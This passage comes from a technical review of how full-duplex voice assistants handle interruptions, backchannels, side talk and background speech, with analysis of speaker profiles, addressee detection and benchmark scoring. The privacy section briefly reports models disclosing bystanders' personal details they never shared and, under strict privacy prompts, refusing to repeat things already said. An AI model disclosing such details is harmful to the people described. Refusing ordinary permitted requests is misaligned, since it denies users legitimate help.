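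The penalty for a false stop covers the whole turn, while the penalty for a miss covers only the part after the interruption, so a false stop never gets the smaller penalty. Under the decision rule, this implies a threshold of at least 0.5. A detector tuned for the best score would suit the recipe reader but be dangerous on the hotline. The score would also overstate the harm of a false stop in an assistant that resumes after half a second.

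LiveKit reports that its sound classifier, after hearing 500 milliseconds of overlapping speech, caught every interruption (100% recall) and that 86% of its stops were justified (86% precision). It also reports that the classifier rejects 51% of the sounds at which VAD would have stopped. If these figures all describe the same recordings, about 42% of those sounds were interruptions, and the classifier stopped for roughly 12% of the rest. In practice it triggers a stop after a median of 216 milliseconds of sound, when its accuracy may be lower than at 500. LiveKit doesn't say how many recordings it used or what was in them.

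These results don't show how well the detector would work in a kitchen, partly because the mix of sounds there may be different. Of Xia and colleagues' conversational clips, 69% contain an interruption, whereas 73% of the overlaps that Levinson and Torreira sampled from phone calls involved a backchannel or a brief agreement. When backchannels are more common relative to interruptions, even a good classifier makes more false stops for each interruption it catches. The clips also have no category for side talk, so a detector could do well in the test and still stop when someone says "Tom, shut the door".

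The classifiers from Xia and colleagues and from LiveKit judge the user's sound without knowing what the assistant was saying. That context is needed to tell an "ok" that means "go on" from one that accepts an offer of four hundred dollars.

The speaker in a recording also can't react to the detector's mistakes. In live use, when the assistant misses "wait", the cook says it again, louder, giving the detector a second, easier chance. If the assistant stops at her first few "mm-hm"s, she may stop saying them, which lowers the false-stop rate without improving the detector.

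## How systems judge whose speech it is and whom it is for

To keep talking when a radio is on or when the user says "Tom, shut the door", an assistant has to work out who is speaking and whom the speech is for. Recognising the user's voice is enough to ignore the radio, because the presenter sounds different. It doesn't help with side talk, when the user is speaking to someone else. In its developers' own test, *JoyAI-Talker* wrongly answered 10% of background speech and 17% of side talk.

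### Recognising the user's voice

A voice profile is a list of numbers that sums up how one person sounds. A system can compute one from the user's opening words, such as a wake word ("Hey Siri") or a first request, so she doesn't have to register. The detector in *FireRedChat* uses a profile in four steps:

1. It turns each 10-millisecond slice of incoming sound into measurements of the energy at different pitches.
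2. It attaches the user's profile to the processed measurements.
3. A network that carries over information from earlier slices estimates the probability that this particular person is speaking.
4. If the probability is high enough, the system stops the assistant's voice.

An ordinary voice activity detector does the same without the profile. The developers trained the network to respond only to the profiled voice, using audio that mixed the target speaker with another speaker in half the cases and with noise in the other half.

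The system got its low false-stop rate this way, but in its makers' test the competing speaker was 20 decibels quieter than the user, with a hundredth of the sound power. Tom at the next counter would be nearly as loud as the cook, so the detector would probably make more mistakes.

A system can also use the profile to isolate the user's voice, removing all other sound before the recording reaches the speech recogniser. *FireRedChat* instead uses the profile only to find the moments when the user is speaking, then passes on the original sound, which still carries clues to her mood and surroundings. Its developers argue that this does almost no harm because their recogniser copes with noise and overlapping voices. But if Tom talks at the same moment as the cook, his words reach the recogniser too.

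A voice profile made from a user's opening words is poor because the sample is short. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Speaker Embedding Self-Augmentation for Personal Voice Activity Detection*, using recordings in which three people speak one after another. With a profile made from 1.5 seconds of speech, the detector caught 74.9% of the speech it should have (its recall). With half a second, recall was 63.0%, or 58.9% with added noise. If an assistant stops only for the profiled voice, it could ignore the cook saying "wait" whenever the detector misses their speech.

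The researchers' remedy is to improve the profile during the conversation. The system cuts the incoming sound into one-second windows, finds the one most similar to the current profile, and mixes it in:

new profile = 0.1 × original + 0.45 × previous + 0.45 × best match

The original keeps a fixed share because an earlier version, which just added each new match, became less accurate over time. Bits of other people's voices got mixed in, and each error made the next more likely. With the formula above, a profile made from half a second of speech worked as well after five updates as one made from a full recording (7.4 seconds on average).

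Sample length is not the only cause of failure. Profiles also work less well if a user records one close to a phone and later speaks from across the room. Similar voices, such as those of two sisters sharing a kitchen, are another problem. Feng and colleagues found that short profiles led to confusion between speakers of the same gender.

On a shared device, a voice profile, however accurate, can belong to the wrong person. If Tom says the wake word and the cook then takes over the recipe, the system has his profile and filters out her "wait". Storing a profile for everyone in the household would let her "wait" through, but it would also let through Tom's remarks to the cook. Profiles therefore suit phone calls and headsets, which usually have one user, better than kitchens. The speaker check in *JoyAI-Talker* is optional.

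### Loudness and direction

Loudness can also help show who is speaking. This is easier on smart glasses, because the wearer's mouth is always close to the microphones. *Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition on Smart Glasses* (2025) simulates recordings on Ray-Ban Meta glasses with the wearer 10 to 25 decibels louder than a bystander, or roughly 10 to 300 times the sound power. A device on a kitchen counter doesn't have this advantage, because a bystander may be louder than the user whenever the user goes to the fridge.

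A device with several microphones can estimate where a sound comes from. In *BEARING* (2026), which studies conversations among several people, a rule that picked whoever sat nearest to the direction of the sound identified the speaker 73.9% of the time. Direction was much less useful for finding the addressee, who could be anywhere in the room. In that task, a transcript alone came within about one point of every richer combination of inputs.

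### Wake words and the first classifiers

Engineers call the task of deciding whether speech is meant for the device "device-directed speech detection". Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) define it in *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* as separating a user's requests to a voice assistant from background speech and side conversations.

With a wake word, the user shows that she is talking to the assistant by saying its name. *Beyond Activation* (2026) notes that wake-word detectors face a trade-off between false alarms and misses. Wake words also suit starting a conversation better than interrupting one. A cook who suddenly realises she has no eggs is likely to say "wait" without saying the assistant's name first.

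For speech without a wake word, the system needs a classifier. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier work. At Amazon, Mallidi and colleagues combined the sound of the utterance, its text and signals from inside the speech recogniser. They reached an equal error rate of 5.2%, meaning that the detector wrongly rejected 5.2% of real requests when set to wrongly accept the same share of other speech. Apple researchers later reported 6.5% using a language model, though on different data. They also found that considering the user's previous request cut false alarms in follow-up speech by 20% to 40%.

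Apple's more recent work makes the detector small enough to run on a device. Chi and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a large speech recogniser's internal representation of sound. This lowered the small model's equal error rate by 26% for requests that began with a wake word and by 19% for follow-ups without one, compared with training it without this step.

With an error rate of about 5%, a detector would still accept many utterances meant for someone else, because most speech in a home isn't for the assistant. Kim and colleagues assume that 8 in every 100 utterances are. At 5.2%, a detector would accept 7.6 of those 8, but also 4.8 of the other 92, so nearly two in five of the utterances it accepted would be mistakes. The proportion should be lower during a reply, when the user is already talking with the assistant.

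### Tone of voice and what came before

People often speak to devices differently from how they speak to each other. Kim and colleagues describe device-directed speech as louder, slower and higher, with a wider range of pitch. They cite an earlier study in which using pitch and voice quality as well as the words lowered the rate of wrongly accepted speech by 8.4%.

Loud, slow speech is likely to be a misleading cue in a kitchen, because a cook who calls to Tom in the next room also raises her voice and speaks slowly. People may also stop speaking to assistants this way as they start to chat with them. In the researchers' own test, between 20% and 40% of the utterances meant for the device were conversational or open-ended, like the questions people ask a general-purpose AI.

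That test covers 60 hours of recordings from homes and offices, with one to four people present. Attention Labs, which makes the system, collected and scored the recordings. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted speech that was meant for the device) with recall (the share of speech meant for the device that was accepted).

| Version of the system | F1 |
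|---|---|
| Microphones and camera | 0.95 |
| Microphones only | 0.86 |
| With camera, without sound direction | 0.81 |
| With camera, without the classifier for the current utterance | 0.74 |
| With camera, without the last 8 seconds of history | 0.57 |

Conversation history matters most because people say "do it again" the same way to devices and to each other. The system gives the utterance a score, multiplies it by a number that depends on the recent conversation, and accepts the utterance if the result is at least 0.70. Both numbers are between 0 and 1. As an invented example, suppose "do it again" scores 0.8. Just after a request to the device, the multiplier might be 0.95, which gives 0.76, and the system accepts. In the middle of a chat with another person, it might be 0.4, which gives 0.32, and the system ignores the words. The test set deliberately includes many ambiguous utterances,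 so history would probably matter less in ordinary talk.

During a reply, however, history can be misleading. The cook has just asked the assistant for the recipe, so the multiplier is high, and this makes the system more likely to accept what she says next to Tom. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if a user speaks to the device, then turns to another person and says "do it again", the system may accept it. Long replies have a different problem, because her request drops out of the window after 8 seconds and the system then has less evidence that "wait" is meant for it.

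Television is the most common cause of false alarms. With a television on, the share of other speech that the system accepted rose from 2.1% to 7.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.82 cut that share to 3.4% but lowered recall by 6 points.

### Requests that don't name the assistant

A system can also use what people say to judge whom they are addressing. *Duplex-MPE* tests this with 2,000 scripted conversations among three or four people and an assistant called Aria. Each conversation has two versions, one in which the request names Aria and one in which only the context shows that it is for the assistant.

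Given transcripts that showed who said what, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to answer 94.7% of the requests that named Aria but only 30.4% of those that didn't. The transcripts removed any difficulty in hearing the words or telling the voices apart, so the model only had to judge whom the words were for. The versions with and without the name also differ in some of the surrounding talk, so the missing name may not explain the whole gap.

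The test also covers eight speech models that work directly on the audio. They answered both versions about equally often, either because they used the context or because the name had no effect. The second explanation probably applies to PersonaPlex, because it stayed silent in only 4% of the turns that called for silence. MiniCPM-o 4.5, the best at staying silent, did so in 93%. It spoke after 4% of the requests that people made to each other or to another device, and after about 95% of the requests to Aria.

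MiniCPM-o was much less reliable once it had started talking. When a person in the room answered the question or told Aria not to bother, it managed to fall silent within two seconds and stay silent only 56% of the time. Deciding whether to start speaking and deciding whether to stop seem to be separate skills, at least in this model.

### Where the speaker is looking

A camera adds the cue that people in a room rely on most easily. In the Attention Labs test, adding a camera raised F1 by 0.03 with one person in a quiet room and by 0.14 with four people and loud noise.

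Some designs use gaze in place of a wake word. Zhang and Rekimoto (*Look and Talk*, 2025) built an assistant for augmented-reality glasses that starts listening after the user has looked at its avatar for two seconds. That delay works for opening a conversation but is far too long for interrupting the assistant. *Beyond Activation* reports an earlier comparison in which users had more successful interactions with a wake word than with gaze, partly because they looked away.

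A language model can rely too heavily on gaze when judging whom a remark is for. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) uses 40 written conversations between two people who share a virtual room with an assistant. Some remarks were ambiguous, such as "What time does that place close?" When the language model Qwen3.6 was not told which way the speaker was facing, it identified the addressee correctly in 56% of remarks where the speaker faced the addressee and 55% of remarks where the speaker faced the other party. Adding one line of text about direction raised the first figure to 99.5% and lowered the second to 9.2%. Warning the model that direction could mislead helped only a little.

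The drop to 9.2% doesn't show that the model made a poor choice. The researchers had deliberately made the wording ambiguous, so direction was the best evidence available, and a person might have chosen the same way. But a cook watching her pan isn't facing the device, so a system that relies this heavily on gaze would miss many of her interruptions.

The virtual room supplied the exact direction of each head. A real camera gives a rougher estimate. In a study of recorded three-person conversations that Al-Ratrout and colleagues cite, adding gaze estimated from video lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 80.6%.

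General-purpose voice models have not gained much from video either. In *VideoFDB*, Mazumdar, Park and colleagues collected 237 clips from two-person video calls to test how models respond to cues such as nods, pauses with averted eyes and interrupting gestures. None of the seven models tested scored higher overall with video than with sound alone. When users interrupted by gesture or expression, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live behaved as expected 60% of the time with sound alone and 40% with video.

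One cause is the frame rate. Most of the models received one frame a second, and a nod or a raised hand may last only a second or two. Raising the rate did not solve the problem. MiniCPM-o 4.5 did best at two frames a second, and its speech became less coherent at higher rates. Some models also described the picture, and Mini-Omni2 responded to most clips with a caption of the scene.

These results don't contradict the gain from the camera in the Attention Labs test. The Attention Labs system extracts gaze direction and body position and gives them to a classifier with a single task, whereas the models in *VideoFDB* have to find the relevant cue in the picture while holding a conversation. The video calls also involve only two people, so they include no side talk, where gaze should help most.

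### Why it is harder while the assistant is talking

Most of these methods were designed to decide whether an assistant should start listening. During a reply, the microphone also picks up the assistant's own voice. The device can subtract the sound it is playing, but the loudspeaker and the room change that sound, so some echo remains. A voice profile helps to reject the echo, which doesn't sound like the user, but the echo also makes the user's voice harder to match. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a detector with built-in echo cancellation wrongly rejected 56% fewer requests during playback.

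Speech over a talking assistant is also short. "Wait" lasts a fraction of a second, which is shorter than one of the windows that Feng and colleagues compare with the profile. It contains little tone of voice to measure and no words that show whom the speaker is addressing.

Finally, the evidence may come too late. If the cook says "Can you shut the door, Tom?", her first two words could easily begin a request to the assistant, and the name comes at the end. *JoyAI-Talker* accepts or rejects an utterance only when it seems complete. That is soon enough to decide whether to reply, but an assistant that waited that long to stop would talk through every real interruption.

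The system can therefore use its quick judgement about who is speaking to decide whether to pause, and its slower judgement about the addressee to decide whether to answer or resume. The radio wouldn't stop such an assistant, but a user saying "Tom, shut the door" would stop it briefly, which breaks the strict rule that it should keep talking through side talk. Gaze could allow a faster decision, since people often turn to each other before they speak, but only if the camera and model are fast enough.

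### The cost to privacy

The assistant has to process Tom's remark to find out that the remark is not meant for it. If 8% of speech is for the device, the other 92% is family conversation, phone calls, visitors and television, and the people speaking may not have agreed to use an assistant.

Where the decision is made affects which audio leaves the device. The Attention Labs system runs on the device and doesn't transmit the audio it rejects. At 100 stretches of speech an hour, its error rates still imply about two mistaken transmissions an hour, or seven with a television on. A server model that decides for itself when to respond, as in full-duplex services, has to receive the rejected speech too. Keeping that speech on the device would also deprive an assistant like Aria of context for later answers.

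Another drawback of a voice profile is that it is biometric data, a measurement of the body that can identify a person. If the profile is stolen, the cook can't change her voice as she could a password. A system that builds the profile from her opening words may do so without her noticing. Deleting it after the conversation limits the risk, but the next conversation then starts with a poor profile again.

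The profile also affects bystanders. To find the user's voice, Feng and colleagues' method computes a voice measurement for each one-second window of sound, including those in which only Tom is speaking. If it picks one of those by mistake, part of his voice ends up in the user's profile.

Knowing who is present can also lead an assistant to reveal too much. Al-Ratrout and colleagues gave their models personal profiles of both people in the room, then had one person ask about the other. The answers became more accurate, but in up to 45.3% of them the model used details the other person had never mentioned in the conversation. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced this, but the strictest wording also made them refuse to repeat things the other person had already said.

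## Scripted overlap tests: Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5

Most of the tests in the last two sections ran a detector on recordings while no assistant was talking. Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 tests the whole assistant. A recorded user asks a question, the assistant starts to answer, and another recording of speech plays over the answer. The test has only about 500 short trials, but companies quote its score when they release a voice model.

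### How a trial works

All the recorded voices in the test are synthetic. The overlapping speech begins about four seconds after the question ends. Lin and colleagues chose that gap by timing five systems, whose replies started 1.2 to 2.3 seconds after the question and lasted 6.8 to 10.3 seconds on average. With GPT-4o, for example, the overlap would typically begin 2.8 seconds into the reply, with more than six seconds left.

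| Overlap | Trials | Voice | Change to the sound | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 200 | The user's | None | Respond |
| Backchannel | 99 | The user's | None | Resume |
| Side talk | 100 | The user's | About 8 decibels quieter, high frequencies weakened, two echoes | Resume |
| Background speech | 100 | Someone else's | 15 decibels quieter, frequencies above 3 kHz cut, one echo | Resume |

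A drop of 8 decibels leaves about a sixth of the sound power, and a drop of 15 leaves about a thirtieth. The changes make the side talk sound as if the user had turned away from the microphone, and the background speech as if it came from across a room. The side talk always opens with a person's name and is unrelated to the question. The backchannels come from a list of short words such as "yeah", "uh-huh" and "totally". *DiffuPlex* (Kim, 2026), a paper on running full-duplex models more efficiently, counts 98 backchannels in the released set, one fewer than Lin and colleagues report.

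A speech recogniser then transcribes what the assistant said, with a time for every word, and GPT-4o judges the part that follows the end of the overlap. For comparison, GPT-4o also sees how the assistant answered the same question without an overlap. It picks one of four labels:

- Respond: the assistant deals with what the overlapping voice said.
- Resume: the assistant ignores the overlap and continues or finishes its earlier answer.
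- Uncertain: the assistant signals that it had trouble hearing or understanding, for example with "Could you repeat?"
- Unknown: the assistant says something unrelated or empty, or nothing at all.

The test also takes two timings:

stop latency = time the assistant falls silent − time the overlapping speech begins

response latency = time the assistant next speaks − time the overlapping speech ends

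Suppose the cook says "wait, I have no eggs" from second 4.0 to second 5.5. If the assistant falls silent at 4.4 and says "No problem" at 6.1, its stop latency is 0.4 seconds and its response latency is 0.6.

Finally, the test compares the assistant's pitch, loudness, speed and estimated naturalness before and after the overlap, which can reveal faults that the labels miss. When Kim ran a version of the speech model PersonaPlex through the test, the model answered 94% of the interruptions, but its speech in those answers sped up from 141 to 220 words a minute.

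### Results from 2025

Lin and colleagues tested two open systems, Freeze-Omni and Moshi, and three commercial ones: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Live, Amazon's Nova Sonic and OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime. The table gives the share of trials with the expected label and then the average stop latency.

| System | Interruption (respond) | Backchannel (resume) | Side talk (resume) | Background speech (resume) |
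|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-Omni | 72%, 1.42 s | 80%, 0.66 s | 25%, 1.39 s | 25%, 0.98 s |
| Moshi | 50%, 1.16 s | 6%, 0.42 s | 19%, 0.87 s | 7%, 0.54 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33%, 2.20 s | 93%, 0.66 s | 99%, 1.69 s | 30%, 0.95 s |
| Nova Sonic | 24%, 2.25 s | 98%, 0.64 s | 90%, 1.77 s | 98%, 1.05 s |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78%, 0.23 s | 70%, 0.21 s | 2%, 0.18 s | 4%, 0.18 s |

GPT-4o had the best result for interruptions, but it also answered 91% of the side talk and 93% of the background speech. It fell silent after about 0.2 seconds whoever was speaking, like a system that stops at any sound. Nova Sonic kept talking through 98% of the backchannels and nearly all the background speech, but also through 71% of the interruptions.

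Lin and colleagues describe these as two strategies, one prioritizing quick repair and the other continuity. This may overstate how well the systems distinguished kinds of speech, because a system that stops for nearly everything or almost nothing will respond correctly to some kinds without telling them apart.

Gemini kept talking through 99% of the side talk but answered 70% of the background speech, even though the background speech was quieter and in a stranger's voice. Loudness and voice therefore can't have guided it. The name at the start of each piece of side talk may have helped it ignore that speech.

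Moshi's result after backchannels is the hardest to interpret. GPT-4o labelled 92% of these trials "unknown", which covers both silence and irrelevant talk. But in Xia and colleagues' detector test, Moshi almost never stopped for an English backchannel. Both results could be right if Moshi often kept talking but said irrelevant things, which is a very different fault from falling silent.

All five systems are now out of date. Google has since released Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 3.8 Live, and OpenAI has moved to GPT-Live. The 2025 results are still useful because their full breakdown shows how the test treats systems whose behavior is known.

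### What the labels and timings miss

The stop latencies can't mean quite what their definition suggests. Nova Sonic resumed after 98% of the backchannels, and its average stop latency for them is 0.64 seconds. If it had talked on, it would have fallen silent only at the end of its reply, nearly seven seconds after the overlap began. Ordinary pauses between phrases don't explain the short latency, since they would come equally soon whatever the user said, and Sonic's average rises to 1.05 seconds for background speech, 1.77 for side talk and 2.25 for interruptions. Gemini's four averages are almost the same as Sonic's, although Gemini answered 70% of the background speech and Sonic 1%.

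The most likely explanation is that the clock stops when the overlapping recording ends. A system that talks straight through would then get a stop latency equal to the length of the recording, about 0.65 seconds for a backchannel and a little over two seconds for an interruption. So a stop latency of 0.65 seconds after "uh-huh" would mean that the assistant kept talking, as it should. Gemini would also have talked through nearly all of the background speech and then answered it anyway.

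GPT-4o's figures are far below these limits, so it did go quiet. It resumed after 70% of the backchannels, but a response labelled "resume" can still include an audible break. On average, GPT-4o fell silent 0.21 seconds after the "uh-huh" began and spoke again 1.32 seconds after it ended. With a backchannel of 0.65 seconds, the listener would have heard about 1.8 seconds of silence before the answer continued, about three times the time it takes callers to expect trouble. The averages include the trials in which GPT-4o didn't resume, so the break before a true resumption may have been somewhat shorter.

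Lin and colleagues measured stop latency only in trials with an overlap, so their results don't show how often a system would have paused at that moment without one.

*How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) uses only the interruption and backchannel trials, leaving out side talk and background speech, which GPT-4o and Freeze-Omni handled worst. It judges the backchannels by the two latencies, without the labels, so a model that talked through "uh-huh" and then went off topic would still do well.

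#### Loudness as a clue

The way Lin and colleagues prepared the recordings might let a system pass without understanding any speech. The interruptions are as loud as the question, while the side talk and background speech are always quieter. An assistant could simply ignore anything clearly quieter than the question and anything shorter than a second. The first rule would make it ignore the side talk or background speech in all 200 trials that contain either, and the second would make it ignore nearly all the backchannels, leaving the interruptions.

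In a kitchen, the same assistant would wrongly stop when the cook raised her voice to talk to Tom. Her "wait" would be too short for it to catch, especially if she said it from the fridge.

The 2025 systems don't seem to have relied on loudness. GPT-4o answered nearly everything, and Gemini answered the quieter of the two kinds more often. Newer models are at greater risk, because a developer who prepares training data in the same way, with side talk always slightly muffled, could unknowingly teach a model to rely on loudness. Playing the same side talk at full volume would show whether a model relies on it.

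The loudness clue in these recordings is unrealistic because it is never wrong. Leaving it out would also be unrealistic, since a real user who turns away from the microphone does sound quieter and duller.

#### The scripts

The overlaps are also more regular than real ones. Listeners usually say "uh-huh" near the end of a unit of talk, but in this test it comes about four seconds after the question, wherever the assistant is in its sentence. The scripts never have the assistant ask a question just before the user says "yeah", so the test can't distinguish a system that understands an "ok" in context from one that ignores every "ok". Passing the backchannel trials therefore doesn't show that the removal firm's agent would recognise a customer's acceptance.

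Each trial also ends after one overlap, and the recorded user can't react to a mistake, a limit that the detector tests share. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) instead uses conversations of several turns, with an automated examiner playing the user.

The fixed gap also works better for replies of seven to ten seconds than for very short ones. An assistant that answers in one short sentence might finish before the overlap begins. Its response to the user would then be an ordinary turn, and the trial would not test overlap.

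### Four situations in one number

When Thinking Machines announced TML-Interaction-Small in May 2026, it reported a score of 77.8 on the test. GPT-Realtime-2.0, GPT-Realtime-1.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen 3.5 Omni, two of them at two settings each, scored between 39.0 and 54.3. The company says all four depend on separate components to manage turns.

GPT-Live-1 later scored 80.1. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on "Full Duplex Bench". It is unclear whether the gain is on the original test or version 1.5, since the announcement covers both. If it is on version 1.5, GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored about 50.

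Neither company explains how it turned four kinds of overlap into one number. Thinking Machines labels its figure only "Average". The simplest method would be to take the share of trials with the expected label for each kind and give the four shares equal weight. Applied to the 2025 results, this gives:

- Nova Sonic: (24 + 98 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 77.5
- GPT-4o: (78 + 70 + 2 + 4) / 4 = 38.5
- An assistant that never stops for anything: (0 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 75

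In three of the four situations the assistant should keep talking, so the average favours systems that seldom stop. An assistant with its microphone switched off while it talks would therefore score 75, higher than all four rival models in Thinking Machines' comparison. Nova Sonic, which ignored most interruptions, would come within 0.3 points of TML-Interaction-Small.

Counting every trial equally would reduce this bias, because interruptions make up 40% of the trials. The assistant that never stops would then score 60, Nova Sonic 67 and GPT-4o 46. The ranking of the three would stay the same.

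The average also gives little information about any single kind of overlap. If the four kinds are weighted equally, a model could score 77.8 by answering only 11% of interruptions and holding through everything else perfectly, since (11.2 + 300) / 4 = 77.8. It could score 80.1 by answering only 20%. The published averages alone don't rule this out, but it is very unlikely that either model behaves this way. Thinking Machines says its model does well in all four situations, and GPT-Live answers interruptions readily in other tests.

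A system that answered every interruption, talked through every backchannel, and replied to all side talk and background speech would score exactly 50. GPT-4o came close to this pattern in 2025, though with weaker results on interruptions and backchannels. The turn-based models in the 2026 comparison may well share the pattern. If so, the newer models score higher mostly because they are better at recognising whom speech is for.

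This also makes ratios between scores misleading. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* describes 77.8 as nearly double GPT-Realtime-2.0's 46.8. It is 1.7 times as high, but neither ratio is much use to a buyer when a system can score 75 by ignoring the user.

The 2.3-point gap between TML-Interaction-Small and GPT-Live-1 is too small to rank them. The test has so few trials that if a model gets about 80% of each kind right, chance alone can move its average by almost 4 points in either direction. The two companies also ran the test separately and may have averaged their results differently.

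### Results by kind of overlap in 2026

Two 2026 papers give separate results for each kind of overlap. *JoyAI-Talker* reports them for its own turn-management layer, Joy-Duplex, and for Gemini 3.1 Live, which JoyAI-Talker's developers tested themselves. Kim reports them for the version of PersonaPlex with extra training in turn-taking and for DiffuPlex, a modification that predicts several steps of the conversation at once to save computation. The table shows the DiffuPlex variant that skips ahead only while it predicts that it will stay silent.

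The last two columns are calculated from these results. "Plain average" gives the four kinds equal weight. "Balanced average" averages the three kinds where the assistant should keep talking, then averages that figure with the result for interruptions. An assistant that never stops and one that answers everything would each have a balanced average of 50.

| System | Interruption (respond) | Backchannel (resume) | Side talk (resume) | Background speech (resume) | Plain average | Balanced average |
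|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy-Duplex | 88% | 96% | 72% | 85% | 85.3 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 77% | 95% | 66% | 66% | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| DiffuPlex | 95% | 92% | 31% | 45% | 65.8 | 75.5 |
| PersonaPlex version | 94% | 74% | 26% | 39% | 58.3 | 70.2 |
| Nova Sonic (2025) | 24% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 77.5 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 78% | 70% | 2% | 4% | 38.5 | 51.7 |
| Never stops | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75.0 | 50.0 |

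The choice of average changes the ranking. On the plain average, Nova Sonic beats Gemini 3.1 Live, even though Gemini answered three times as many interruptions. On the balanced average, Nova Sonic ranks below every 2026 system in the table. DiffuPlex and Gemini 3.1 Live are less than a point apart on the balanced average, but DiffuPlex would better suit a driver travelling alone, and Gemini would better suit a cook with company.

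Interruptions and backchannels are now close to solved under these scripted conditions. Every 2026 system did worst on side talk, though Gemini 3.1 Live did equally badly on background speech. The PersonaPlex version answered 60% of the side talk, with an average stop latency of 0.53 seconds, against 1.7 seconds or more for the 2025 systems that mostly kept talking. So it usually fell silent early in the user's aside and then replied to it. Even Joy-Duplex, the best of the 2026 systems, failed to resume in more than a quarter of the side-talk trials, although the aside always opened with somebody's name.

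Progress has also been uneven within one company's models. From Gemini 2.0 Flash Live to Gemini 3.1 Live, the share of interruptions answered rose from 33% to 77%, and the share of background speech ignored rose from 30% to 66%. But the share of side talk ignored fell from 99% to 66%, so the later model stops more often when the user is talking to someone else.

Joy-Duplex missed 12% of the interruptions and talked on through 7%. Its developers blame this on the step that rejects speech not meant for the assistant, which they set to be cautious when the sound was ambiguous. They made the usual trade-off, accepting more missed interruptions to get fewer false stops. They report labels but no latencies, so their results don't show how long the voice was silent before it resumed.

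These figures don't count a check such as "was that for me?" as correct, although Lin and colleagues do. Counting such checks would hardly change the figures, because no system in their results or Kim's gave an "uncertain" reply in more than 5% of side-talk or background-speech trials.

#### Two scores for the same Gemini

*JoyAI-Talker* and Thinking Machines report conflicting results for Gemini 3.1 Live. The plain average of the *JoyAI-Talker* figures is 76.0, or 76.1 if every trial counts equally. Thinking Machines reports 54.3 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its lowest reasoning setting and 45.5 at a high one.

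A different way of averaging can't explain the difference, because all four *JoyAI-Talker* figures are 66% or higher, and so is any weighted average of them. Either the two companies scored individual trials differently, perhaps because they used different rules or judges, or Gemini behaved differently in their runs. Gemini's behavior may have changed because developers can adjust how readily Google's service treats a sound as speech, or because Google updated the service between the runs.

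Both companies were testing a competitor and had an interest in a low score for it. Self-interest is therefore a somewhat less likely explanation for the higher figure, but that doesn't show which setup was fairer. If Thinking Machines' settings made Gemini unusually easy to interrupt, they may also have lowered the scores of the other turn-based models in its comparison, and the lead of 23 points or more would partly reflect the settings.

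Kim's results are another reason for caution. DiffuPlex aims to save computation while keeping the behaviour of the model it modifies, yet the share of backchannels after which the assistant resumed rose from 74% to 92%. About two-thirds of that change came from the "unknown" label, which fell from 13% to 1%. The plain average rose 7.5 points as a side effect of a speed improvement. Kim also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, so comparisons with the 2025 results are only rough.

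### Tests in Indian languages

Lin and colleagues designed version 1.5 so that others could swap in recordings in new languages. The largest multilingual test so far, *IndicFDB* (Roy, Banga and colleagues, 2026), builds on the original Full-Duplex-Bench instead. It contains 12,350 samples in ten languages spoken in India, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Indian English. Most of the samples come from about 50,000 hours of recorded conversations between two people.

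Like the original, it has no side talk or background speech. Its backchannel trials are about when the assistant should murmur "mm-hm" while the user talks. Only the interruption trials, 300 per language, concern when a talking assistant should stop. Language experts translated these scripts, and a speech synthesiser read them out.

All seven systems tested succeeded in at least 95% of the interruption trials, but the standard is low. The researchers count any stretch of the assistant's speech that starts after the interruption begins and lasts more than a second, so an assistant that paused briefly and then continued its old answer would succeed. The quality rating is more informative. One model transcribes each reply, and a language model then translates it into English if necessary and scores it from 0 to 5 for how well it fits the interruption.

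GPT-Live scored 4.98 in Indian English, 4.55 in Punjabi and 4.00 in Gujarati. Gemini 3.8 Live scored 4.95 in Gujarati with the same transcription and translation, so GPT-Live's drop probably comes from its replies. The Hindi model Human-1 spoke after 96% of interruptions but had a rating of only 0.56, so the success rate alone can be misleading. Some of the researchers had helped build Human-1 or PersonaPlex, two of the systems compared.

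The commercial systems differed more clearly in speed. GPT-Live began its reply 0.14 to 0.32 seconds after the interruption ended, while Gemini and xAI's Grok took between 1.1 and 1.9 seconds. GPT-Live was also less likely to wait when users paused briefly mid-turn. It waited in 24% of the Bengali samples and 74% of the Tamil ones, while Gemini and Grok waited in at least 99% of samples in every language tested.

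People often hesitate in the middle of an interruption, so an assistant that replies quickly may cut them off. A cook who says "wait, I have..." and opens the fridge to look may get an answer before she reaches "no eggs". Neither Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 nor the interruption trials in the Indian languages would show this problem, because in both the user knows from the start exactly what to say. A quick reply therefore appears to have no drawback in these tests.

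The recordings also help to estimate what a backchannel score means for a user. Listeners in them gave between 0.070 and 0.098 backchannels a second, or about ten in a two-minute explanation. The true rate is probably lower, since Roy and colleagues selected clips with at least one. If each backchannel carries the same independent risk of making the assistant lose its place, an assistant that resumes after 96% of them, as Joy-Duplex did, would get through all ten about two times in three. One that resumes after 74%, as the PersonaPlex version did, would get through all ten about one time in twenty.

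## Simulated customer calls: τ-Voice

τ-Voice, which the customer-service company Sierra published in March 2026, puts many overlaps into one phone call and checks at the end whether the agent did what the caller asked. This can show how a false stop or a missed interruption affects the rest of a conversation, which a scripted trial can't do because it ends after one overlap. For example, a call fails if an "mm-hmm" makes the agent lose its place and it never changes the delivery address as requested.

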